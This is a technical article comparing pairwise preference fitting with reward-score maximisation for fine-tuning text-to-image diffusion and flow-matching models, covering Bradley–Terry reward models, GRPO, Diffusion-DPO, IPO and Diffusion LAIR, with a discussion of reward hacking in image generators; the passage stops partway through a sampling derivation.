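# Fitting Pairwise Preferences or Maximising Reward Scores in Text-to-Image Training

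## Two ways to train an image generator on human preferences

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a huge collection of captioned pictures, but the results often miss what people want. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists wrong object counts, distorted limbs and styles far from mainstream taste among the usual faults. Developers therefore fine-tune the generator on human preferences, using judgements either of how good an image is or of which image is better.

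Score maximisation uses a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people would like an image for a given prompt. The reward model scores each generated image, and training pushes the scores up. Preference fitting uses only which of two images is better, not by how much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) draw roughly this contrast in *Pref-GRPO* and argue for preference fitting. They reason that when two images are close in quality, picking the better one is usually more reliable than scoring each accurately, so comparisons leave the generator fewer errors to exploit. The premise is plausible, but whether the conclusion follows depends on how training uses the scores.

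### From noise to image

The generators in this debate are mostly diffusion or flow-matching models. As Wu, Si and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*, diffusion training adds Gaussian noise to a real image in small steps until only noise remains, and teaches a network to remove the noise one step at a time. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

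Flow matching replaces the gradual corruption with a straight line. If $x_0$ is a real image and $x_1$ is noise, the points in between are

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and the network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from image to noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts at $t=1$ and moves against the predicted velocity until $t=0$.

A person or a reward model evaluates only the finished image, but the generator produces it in many steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained in *Flow-GRPO*, takes 40 steps by default. Training has to spread one evaluation across all the steps.

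### How people's choices become data

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues collected comparisons through a web application. A user types a prompt, gets two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. Their experiments used 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) still relies on the dataset. The dataset's records include user identifiers, so a researcher can fit separate preferences for each of 631 frequent users.

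For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used a team of 57 contractors. One annotator ranked four images from best to worst for each training prompt, and the researchers derived six pairs from each ranking, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 comparisons. The six pairs from a ranking are not independent opinions. A ranking also cannot record a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so any such inconsistency in people's taste is lost. Xu and colleagues likewise had annotators rank between four and nine images per prompt, which gave 136,892 pairs, but the annotators first rated the images for faithfulness to the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness, so the same annotation job produced both absolute ratings and comparisons.

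People often disagree about these pairs. In the test data of Wu, Hao and colleagues, two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time overall. They agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with images from GLIDE, a much weaker generator by the researchers' measure, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how noisy preferences are in reinforcement learning, where all the competing images come from one generator and tend to resemble each other.

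### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Every image $x$ for a prompt $c$ has a score $r(x,c)$, and the chance that people prefer one image to another is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. In the notation of Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, with $x_w$ for the preferred image and $x_l$ for the other,

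$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two images' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every image for the prompt "a red bicycle" changes no predicted preference, because the tens cancel. The constant can also differ for each prompt. Scores learned from pairs therefore have no fixed zero, and nothing in ordinary comparison data prevents a mediocre image for one prompt from outscoring an excellent image for another. The network's design determines these offsets without any human judgement.

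To fit the scores, researchers minimise the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)$$

over the labelled pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred image ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the preferred image behind by 1, the loss is 1.31.

Three widely used reward models were trained this way. PickScore, by Kirstain and colleagues, is a version of CLIP (a network that places images and texts in a shared vector space) fine-tuned on the Pick-a-Pic choices. HPSv2, by Wu, Hao and colleagues, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on their contractors' rankings. ImageReward, by Xu and colleagues, is built on BLIP, another image-and-text network, and trained on their annotators' rankings. The PickScore and HPSv2 papers write the loss as a softmax over two scores, which equals the sigmoid above. PickScore is also trained on ties, with a target of 50% for each image.

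All three are pointwise reward models, which score each image on its own. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward, which can either score one image or pick the better of two, depending on the instruction. UnifiedReward is built from a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input.

On unseen Pick-a-Pic choices, PickScore agreed with the user 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing. Random guessing scores above 50% because the accuracy measure gives partial credit around ties. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but the annotators were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who did not know what the user had in mind. PickScore therefore seems to predict a user's choice about as well as a stranger does.

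### Four meanings of "pairwise"

Papers attach the word "pairwise" to four parts of a training system, and a system can have some of them without the others.

- The data are pairwise if people chose between two images for the same prompt.
- The loss of a reward model is pairwise if it depends on the difference between two scores. The resulting model can still be pointwise.
- A pairwise judge is a model that takes two images for the same prompt as input and outputs which is better.
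- The objective of the generator is pairwise if training favours an image because it beat another one, whatever the size of the gap.

In the human-preference experiment in *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues trained their generator to raise PickScore. Kirstain's team had trained PickScore with a pairwise loss on people's comparisons of image pairs, but it scores each image separately. Training a generator to raise that score is therefore score maximisation, as is training one to raise HPSv2 or ImageReward. Saying that a system "learned from pairwise preferences" does not specify the system's training objective.

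About half of UnifiedReward's image-generation training data consists of single-image ratings, and the model is trained with the ordinary language-model loss to produce the correct written answer. Wang, Zang and colleagues then used it to prepare data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on labelled pairs without a separate reward model in the training loop. They generated a batch of images, split it into pairs, and used UnifiedReward to pick a winner in each pair and then score every image. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser became the training pair. The generator was trained to fit preferences, but pointwise scores determined which pair it learned from.

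Diffusion-DPO applies DPO to diffusion models. *Pref-GRPO* keeps reinforcement learning and uses each image's win rate as its reward. The win rate is the share of comparisons an image wins against the other images for the same prompt.

### Score maximisation with a KL penalty

Score maximisation has a compact statement. With $p_\theta$ for the generator under training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the starting model and $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of prompts, the aim is

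$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D},\, x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

The expectation is the average score of the generator's images. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of images has moved from that of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt makes no difference, because it raises the average by the same amount whatever the generator does. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

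The KL penalty is optional. Of the two early methods that Wu, Si and colleagues contrast in their survey, DDPO maximises the expected reward alone, while DPOK adds the penalty, and DPOK's developers reported better images with it. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality held up, but the variety of the images collapsed. In their flow-matching setting, the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict at each step.

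### GRPO step by step

Most recent methods that train image generators to maximise a reward score use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO for training language models on mathematics, as a variant of an older reinforcement learning method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs an extra network to estimate the expected score of an attempt. GRPO instead uses the average score of several attempts at the same prompt. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general loop for flow-matching models as follows.

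1. Sample a group. The generator makes $G$ images for one prompt, each from noise. Ordinary flow matching is deterministic once the starting noise is given, which leaves too little to explore, so Liu and colleagues inject fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. They also cut the number of steps to 10 during training to save time.
2. Score the group. The reward model gives each finished image a reward $R_i$.
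3. Subtract the group's mean reward. Images above the average now have positive values, and images below it negative ones.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training should make an image more or less likely:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

5. Update the generator with clipping. For each denoising step, let $\rho$ be the probability of that step under the updated generator divided by its probability under the generator that made the image. Training maximises the average of

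$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

usually minus the KL penalty.

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the generator. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, a step stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely if its image has a positive advantage, or 20% less likely if the advantage is negative. The loop then repeats with new prompts and images.

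Suppose four images score 27.0, 27.2, 27.4 and 27.6. The mean is 27.3 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Every denoising step that led to the last image gets the same +1.34, even if one step fixed the lighting and another added a sixth finger. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out this simplification.

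GRPO therefore already compares images within a group. An image with a high score gets a negative advantage if the group's mean is higher still, and subtracting that mean removes the arbitrary constant in the Bradley–Terry scores. The advantages still depend on how the scores are spaced. If the four images had scored 27.0, 27.0, 27.0 and 27.6, the best one would have got +1.73 rather than +1.34, although it is first in both groups. Preference fitting discards this spacing. The two approaches are thus more alike than the phrase "absolute scores" suggests, at least when the score maximiser uses GRPO.

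Dividing by the standard deviation fails if all the scores in a group are identical, so implementers add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes a bias that the division causes in GRPO for language models. When nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow. Image scores can bunch together in the same way.

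### Reward hacking and calibration

A reward model only approximates people's judgement, so training can raise the reward while making the images worse by the standard the reward was meant to represent. This is called reward hacking. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, produced a clear example by training Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images token by token, to raise its HPSv2 score. The score rose, but the images became garish and over-saturated and followed the prompt less closely. Liu and colleagues also count a loss of variety as reward hacking, so a set of individually attractive images can qualify if they are too alike.

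Reward hacking can occur wherever a reward model judges images poorly. Su and colleagues held an image fixed and checked whether reward models scored a correct caption higher than an incorrect one. On a test of the relative positions of objects, ImageReward got 52.0% right, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%, where guessing gives 50%. A generator trained on any of these scores would get almost no extra reward for putting a cup on the correct side of a plate.

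Calibration is a separate property. Scores are calibrated if equal scores mean equal quality, and equal gaps mean equal differences in quality, across images and prompts. Hong and colleagues report HPSv2 scores for a few images that people had marked as free of visible defects. An image for "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair" scored 0.329, and one for a handbag to the left of a toaster scored 0.227. (The HPSv2 paper multiplies these values by 100.) The shoe image may be somewhat nicer, but Bradley–Terry training never compared images across these two prompts, so the 0.10 difference has no agreed meaning.

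GRPO subtracts each group's mean, which removes constant offsets between prompts but not scoring errors among images for the same prompt. HPSv2 gave a defective version of the handbag picture 0.290, well above the clean one. Across 202 pairs of a clean and a defective image, it scored the clean image higher in only 108. Because these errors are in the ranking, knowing the exact size of each gap would not correct them. A judge that compared the two handbag pictures directly would help only if it chose the clean one.

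## Diffusion-DPO: learning directly from pairs of images

Researchers first applied preference fitting to diffusion models at the end of 2023. The best-known earlier methods were only months old, and all of them maximised a reward model's score.

### The score maximisers of 2023

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO, which treats image generation as a chain of decisions. At each denoising step the generator has a prompt and a noisy image, and its decision is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. Only the finished image earns a reward. This gets around a real difficulty. Nobody can readily compute the probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular finished image, because countless paths through the noise end there. A single step is much easier, since it is a draw from a Gaussian distribution with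 a known mean and variance. DDPO therefore adjusts the probabilities of the steps, following the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big],$$

where $x_0$ is the finished image and $x_t$ the noisy image with $t$ steps to go. Black and colleagues also normalised each reward by a running mean and standard deviation for its prompt. DDPO thus already measured images against others for the same prompt, as GRPO does now.

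Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards, and two of them visibly failed. When they rewarded images for being hard to compress, the generator eventually produced pure noise. In another experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Black and colleagues had no general remedy and picked by hand the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate, so most of the pictures in their paper come from before that point.

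Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) combined a similar update with a KL penalty in *DPOK*. The divergence between two distributions of finished images is as hard to compute as the image probabilities themselves, so they penalised an upper bound on it, the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its ImageReward score. When they removed the penalty in a test on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", the generator could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. In a larger run on 183 prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58, while a separate aesthetics score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35. The steady aesthetics score is reassuring, although it would probably not reveal whether an object in the prompt was missing from the image.

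Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, used more information from the reward model. Most reward models are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, then trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Their method, AlignProp, reached a given HPSv2 score in 48 minutes, while DDPO took roughly 23 hours. But when they traced the effect back through every step, the generator collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image whatever the prompt. Going back a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, prevented this. Crowd workers then preferred the quality of AlignProp's images to the original generator's in 79.2% of comparisons, and to DDPO's in 82.4%. Training a generator hard to raise a score can therefore produce images that people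 like, at least if training stops in time.

A year later, *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested DDPO and AlignProp for over-optimisation more systematically. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward model and tracked its score on another, for example training on PickScore and testing on HPSv2. For the same training reward, DDPO and AlignProp did worse on the second score than the researchers' own method, TDPO-R, which estimates a reward for every denoising step and periodically resets part of the network that makes the estimates. Updating DDPO 100 times per round instead of twice made it learn faster but over-optimise more. When the researchers compared images with nearly equal aesthetics scores, around 7, those from DDPO and AlignProp had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight.

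A second reward model is an imperfect check, since PickScore and HPSv2 are both versions of CLIP and may well miss the same faults. More importantly, these four papers show that maximising a score can lead to over-optimisation, but none of them trains a generator on pairs, so they leave open whether learning from comparisons would do better.

### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced DPO for language models. Its derivation starts from score maximisation with a KL penalty. With the KL divergence written out, the aim for a single prompt $c$ is to find the distribution $p$ that maximises

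$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[r(x,c)-\beta\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\Big].$$

Suppose we take the starting model and make each image more likely according to its score:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta},\qquad Z(c)=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}.$$

The term $Z(c)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into

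$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p^*\big)+\beta\log Z(c).$$

The second term does not depend on $p$. The KL divergence is zero if $p$ equals $p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the optimum. If two images are equally likely under the starting model and one scores 1 higher, then with $\beta=1$ the optimal generator produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000.

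The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

An image's reward is therefore, up to a constant for the prompt, the logarithm of how much more likely the optimal generator makes it. Researchers call this log-ratio the implicit reward. Computing $Z(c)$ would mean summing over every possible image, but the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. Putting the generator under training in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$:

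$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right).$$

This is the loss researchers use to fit a Bradley–Terry reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the score. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the likelihood under the generator, relative to the starting model, becomes higher for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

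DPO is simple to run. It is a supervised objective that works on an existing dataset, so training needs neither a reward model nor newly generated samples (*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, 2024). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its main drawback is that it only works with preference data, whereas policy-gradient methods such as DDPO accept any reward, including one that a program can verify. In practice this restriction is easy to work around, because anyone who has a score can generate two images and label the higher-scoring one as preferred.

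### Denoising errors in place of probabilities

The log-ratios in DPO are easy to compute for a language model, which gives the probability of each word. They are harder to compute for a diffusion model, because a dataset of image pairs contains only the finished pictures and not the denoising steps that produced them. DDPO avoids this problem because it generates its own images and can record every step.

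Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, measures how well the generator can denoise an image instead of how likely it is to produce it. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, set out the resulting procedure:

1. Take a preferred and a rejected image for the same prompt, and choose a random noise level.
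2. Add noise $\epsilon$ to each image.
3. Let the current generator and the frozen starting model each predict the noise, and measure their squared errors.
4. For each image, compute how much smaller the current generator's error is than the starting model's:

$$s_\theta(x)=\omega_t\Big(\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2-\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2\Big).$$

5. Use these improvements in the DPO loss:

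$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x_w)-s_\theta(x_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level, often a constant. The substitution is reasonable because the usual diffusion training loss comes from a bound on the image's log-probability, so a model that denoises an image better tends to give it a higher probability. But the difference between two bounds may not equal the difference between the log-probabilities, and each update estimates the difference between the bounds from only one noise level and one draw of noise per image.

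Suppose the starting model's error is 0.100 on both images, and training changes it to 0.099 on the preferred image and 0.101 on the rejected one. With $\omega_t=1$ and $\beta=2000$, the sigmoid's input is 4 and the loss is 0.02. Such a large $\beta$ is normal because the differences in error are so small. Wallace and colleagues used 2000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5000 for SDXL, a larger generator.

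Now suppose the errors become 0.101 and 0.105. The generator has got worse at denoising both images, including the one people preferred, but the quantity inside the sigmoid is 8, so the loss is lower still. So even without a reward model, Diffusion-DPO has a failure in which the loss improves but the images may not.

Wallace and colleagues trained both generators on version 2 of Pick-a-Pic. After they removed ties, the dataset had 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. They then asked people to compare images from the fine-tuned SDXL and the original, and took the majority vote of five raters. The fine-tuned model won 70.0% of the comparisons on PartiPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, and 64.7% on the HPSv2 prompts. Against a version of SDXL with an extra refinement model, it won 69% on PartiPrompts and 64% on the HPSv2 prompts.

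These human judgements are stronger evidence than another reward model's score. But they compare each trained model with its starting model, and AlignProp had also beaten its own starting model by a wide margin. The training pairs came from an early version of SDXL and a fine-tuned relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Stable Diffusion 1.5 could improve partly by imitating better pictures. Wallace and colleagues found that training on the preferred images alone helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 but harmed SDXL, so SDXL's gain is better evidence that the comparisons themselves were useful.

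*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces D3PO, which treats image generation as a series of denoising steps, as DDPO does. The generator makes two images and records the steps that produced each one, people pick the better image, and training applies the DPO loss to the individual steps. D3PO therefore needs no approximation based on denoising errors, but people have to judge newly generated images.

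### The same optimum by another route

The derivation complicates the argument that preference fitting resists reward hacking. Under ideal conditions, running DPO produces the same generator, $p^*$, as fitting a reward model to the same comparisons and maximising its score with a KL penalty, provided both methods use the same $\beta$. The conditions are that the comparisons are unlimited and cover every possible image, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the generator can represent any distribution.

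If annotators consistently prefer garish colours, the reward model will learn to give saturated images high scores, and DPO will make those images more likely by exactly as much as training against the reward model would. Leaving out the reward model therefore does not remove a bias in the data. Any advantage of DPO must come from differences between real training and this ideal case.

The comparisons cover only a tiny share of possible images. A reward model has to extrapolate to the images that the generator produces during training, and maximising its score will lead the generator to images that the model scores wrongly. DPO does not score new images, so it cannot exploit such errors, but it also gets no information about those images. If the fine-tuned generator starts producing strange pictures unlike any in the dataset, no term in the loss measures this.

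The KL penalty also applies to different images. Fan and colleagues point out that in online training it applies to the new images the generator produces. In DPO the restraint comes only from log-ratios on the dataset's images, and Diffusion-DPO replaces these with noisy estimates. It is hard to predict whether optimising against a flawed reward model will do more damage than training without scoring the generator's own images.

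### When a preference is nearly certain

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They distinguished maximising a Bradley–Terry reward from maximising the probability that people prefer the result, two aims that researchers often treat as the same.

If people prefer one image to another with probability $q$, the Bradley–Terry model puts the gap between their scores at

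$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

This reward gap grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. A preference of 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2, one of 99% to a gap of 4.6, and one of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. Going from 99% to 99.9% changes the outcome of fewer than one comparison in a hundred, but it widens the gap as much as going from 50% to 91%.

This can change which generator counts as better. Suppose we compare two generators against a fixed reference image with a score of zero. Every image from generator A beats the reference 60% of the time, so A's average reward is 0.41. Half of generator B's images win 99.9% of the time and the other half win only 10% of the time. B's average reward is 2.35, but people would prefer its images to the reference only 55% of the time. Maximising the reward therefore favours B, while maximising the probability of being preferred favours A.

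The KL penalty does not reliably contain the effect. Using the formula for $p^*$, the ratio between the optimal probabilities of the two images is

$$\frac{p^*(x_w\mid c)}{p^*(x_l\mid c)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $q$ is exactly 1, the ratio is infinite for any penalty strength $\beta$, so the optimal generator never produces the rejected image. This extreme case is common in data because when only one user has judged a pair, the observed preference is 100%, even if another user would have chosen differently.

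The same problem could arise for a reward model, which would have to learn an infinite gap in scores. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models tend to underfit such data, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO loses this accidental protection because it skips the reward model, which suggests nearly the reverse of the claim that comparisons are safer than scores.

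Their alternative, IPO, maximises the average preference probability minus a KL penalty. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, no image can earn an unlimited reward. For labelled pairs, IPO replaces the DPO loss with

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO gives the generator a finite target for the gap, and overshooting it increases the loss. Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with a handful of options, so they did not measure how much the effect matters for images. In Diffusion-DPO, a short training run and the overlap between many inconsistent judgements probably keep the gaps from growing without limit. The distinction still matters for image generation because the win rate within a group is also an average preference, and is therefore bounded.

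### Fixed pairs or fresh images

DPO usually learns from a fixed dataset, while DDPO and GRPO generate new images as they train. A direct comparison of DPO with either method therefore varies at least two things: how the objective uses the feedback and where the images come from.

In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, DPOK trained on 20,000 images that it generated during training, while a supervised method trained on 20,000 images from the original generator, weighted by reward. Eight raters on average preferred DPOK's results for both image quality and faithfulness to the prompt. Training on newly generated images may explain this preference, but the two methods also used different losses.

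Black and colleagues tried to separate the two factors. They used reward-weighted regression, which trains on generated images with the ordinary denoising loss and gives more weight to high-reward ones. They gave each batch the same number of gradient updates and varied how often the generator produced a new batch. More frequent batches helped up to a point and then hurt. But more batches also meant more updates in total, so the benefit may not have come entirely from fresher images. The method did not match DDPO's final reward at any setting, which suggests that fresh images alone do not explain DDPO's advantage. Because both methods used scores, the experiment does not isolate the effect of discarding the size of the gaps between scores.

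The *Flow-GRPO* paper contains a closer comparison. Liu and colleagues ran DPO both offline, with pairs from the starting generator, and online, with pairs refreshed during training. Both versions paired the best- and worst-scoring images in each group. Online DPO did better than offline DPO, and Flow-GRPO reached a higher reward than either. The gap between the two DPO versions is good evidence that fresh images help. Flow-GRPO's lead is harder to interpret because DPO used only two images from each group, and because the researchers measured success by the reward, which reward hacking inflates.

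Training on newly generated images does not always work better than DPO. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token. DPO did better on prompts like those in training, and GRPO did somewhat better on a different benchmark. The choice of reward model affected how well both methods generalised. A reward model also labelled the pairs for DPO, so its errors could affect the generator under either method. Janus-Pro can compute the probability of an image directly, so DPO did not need the denoising approximation, and its good result may not carry over to diffusion models.

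### Diffusion LAIR: using scores on a fixed dataset

Wang and colleagues developed Diffusion LAIR, which trains on a fixed dataset, as Diffusion-DPO does, but uses the scores of many images instead of a winner and a loser. They collected all the Pick-a-Pic images for each prompt into one list, with at most 30 images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10 for SDXL, and scored them with PickScore.

Training turns the scores $r_i$ of the $N$ images in a list into weights:

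$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}-\frac{1}{N}.$$

The weights sum to zero, so some are positive and others negative. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the best image dominates. For scores of 21.0, 21.5 and 22.0 and $\tau=0.5$, the weights are −0.24, −0.09 and +0.33. With $\tau=0.05$ they are about −0.33, −0.33 and +0.67, so the two lower-scoring images get almost the same weight.

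The loss uses the same denoising improvement $s_i$ as Diffusion-DPO:

$$-\sum_i w_i s_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2.$$

Its first part improves denoising for images with positive weights and worsens it for those with negative weights. The second part penalises large changes in either direction. For each image the loss is lowest at

$$s_i^*=\frac{N w_i}{2\lambda},$$

which is finite. Diffusion LAIR thus avoids the unlimited gap that Azar and colleagues criticised, as IPO does, but it keeps the information about how far apart the scores are.

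Wang and colleagues compared it with Diffusion-DPO and four later offline methods: DSPO, Diffusion-KTO, MaPO and InPO. They generated five images for each of 1,632 PartiPrompts and scored them automatically. GenEval, a separate benchmark, checks whether images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. The table shows the main results. InPO was the strongest competitor on most of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores.

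| Generator | Fine-tuning | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 21.243 | 0.2738 | 0.165 | 42.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 21.497 | 0.2773 | 0.354 | 43.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | InPO | 21.735 | 0.2842 | 0.720 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion LAIR | 21.992 | 0.2860 | 0.811 | 51.44 |
| SDXL | None | 22.425 | 0.2843 | 0.776 | 55.05 |
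| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 22.693 | 0.2894 | 1.066 | 57.23 |
| SDXL | InPO | 22.723 | 0.2908 | 1.045 | – |
| SDXL | Diffusion LAIR | 22.765 | 0.2920 | 1.104 | 59.16 |

The improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is large and extends well beyond PickScore, the only score used in training. The lead over Diffusion-DPO is much smaller on SDXL. SDXL's accuracy at counting objects fell from 42.81 to 39.69, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 45.62. The evaluation used no human raters.

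The comparison with Diffusion-DPO also changes both the training method and the labels. Diffusion-DPO was trained on individual users' choices, while Diffusion LAIR was trained on scores from PickScore, a model fitted to many such choices that may smooth out some of their noise. Better labels could account for part of the gain.

Wang and colleagues therefore also varied the information used by their own method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward was 0.811 with the full scores, 0.780 with only the identity of the best image, and 0.579 with the complete ranking but evenly spaced scores. They conclude that identifying the best image accounts for much of the benefit and that the size of the gaps between scores adds to it. The first conclusion is better supported. Even spacing also changes how strongly the best image dominates the weights, so the poor result for rankings does not isolate the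 effect of the gaps.

Longer lists improved Diffusion LAIR's scores only slightly. On a sample of 100 prompts, limiting each list to two images gave an ImageReward of 0.718, compared with 0.748 for lists of up to 30. PickScore fell only from 21.950 to 21.886. Most of Diffusion LAIR's advantage over Diffusion-DPO thus seems to come from its labels or the form of its loss, rather than from training on more than two images at a time.

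The researchers also added random noise to the PickScore values before training. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 lowered ImageReward from 0.811 to 0.699, still far above the original generator's 0.165. But random errors partly cancel out across many images, whereas a reward model that consistently overrates saturated colours pushes every update in the same direction. Diffusion LAIR trains on a fixed dataset, so it cannot raise the score further by generating ever more saturated images, as an online method can, but it can still learn to favour the most saturated images in the dataset.

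## Reward hacking in FLUX.1-dev and the small-differences explanation

A generator that trains on images it has just generated can keep raising a reward model's score for as long as training runs. The argument that this leads to reward hacking, and that training on pairwise comparisons would work better, rests largely on experiments with FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching generator from Black Forest Labs. Researchers had to change how flow-matching generators sample images before they could train them with GRPO.

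### Adding noise to flow-matching sampling

In a step of size $h$, an ordinary flow-matching generator moves the noisy image $x_t$ against the predicted velocity:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Nothing in this step is random, so GRPO has too little to explore. The clipped update also requires the probability of each denoising step under the old and new generators, which takes a lot of computation for a deterministic process.

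In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues solved both problems with a different step:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z,$$

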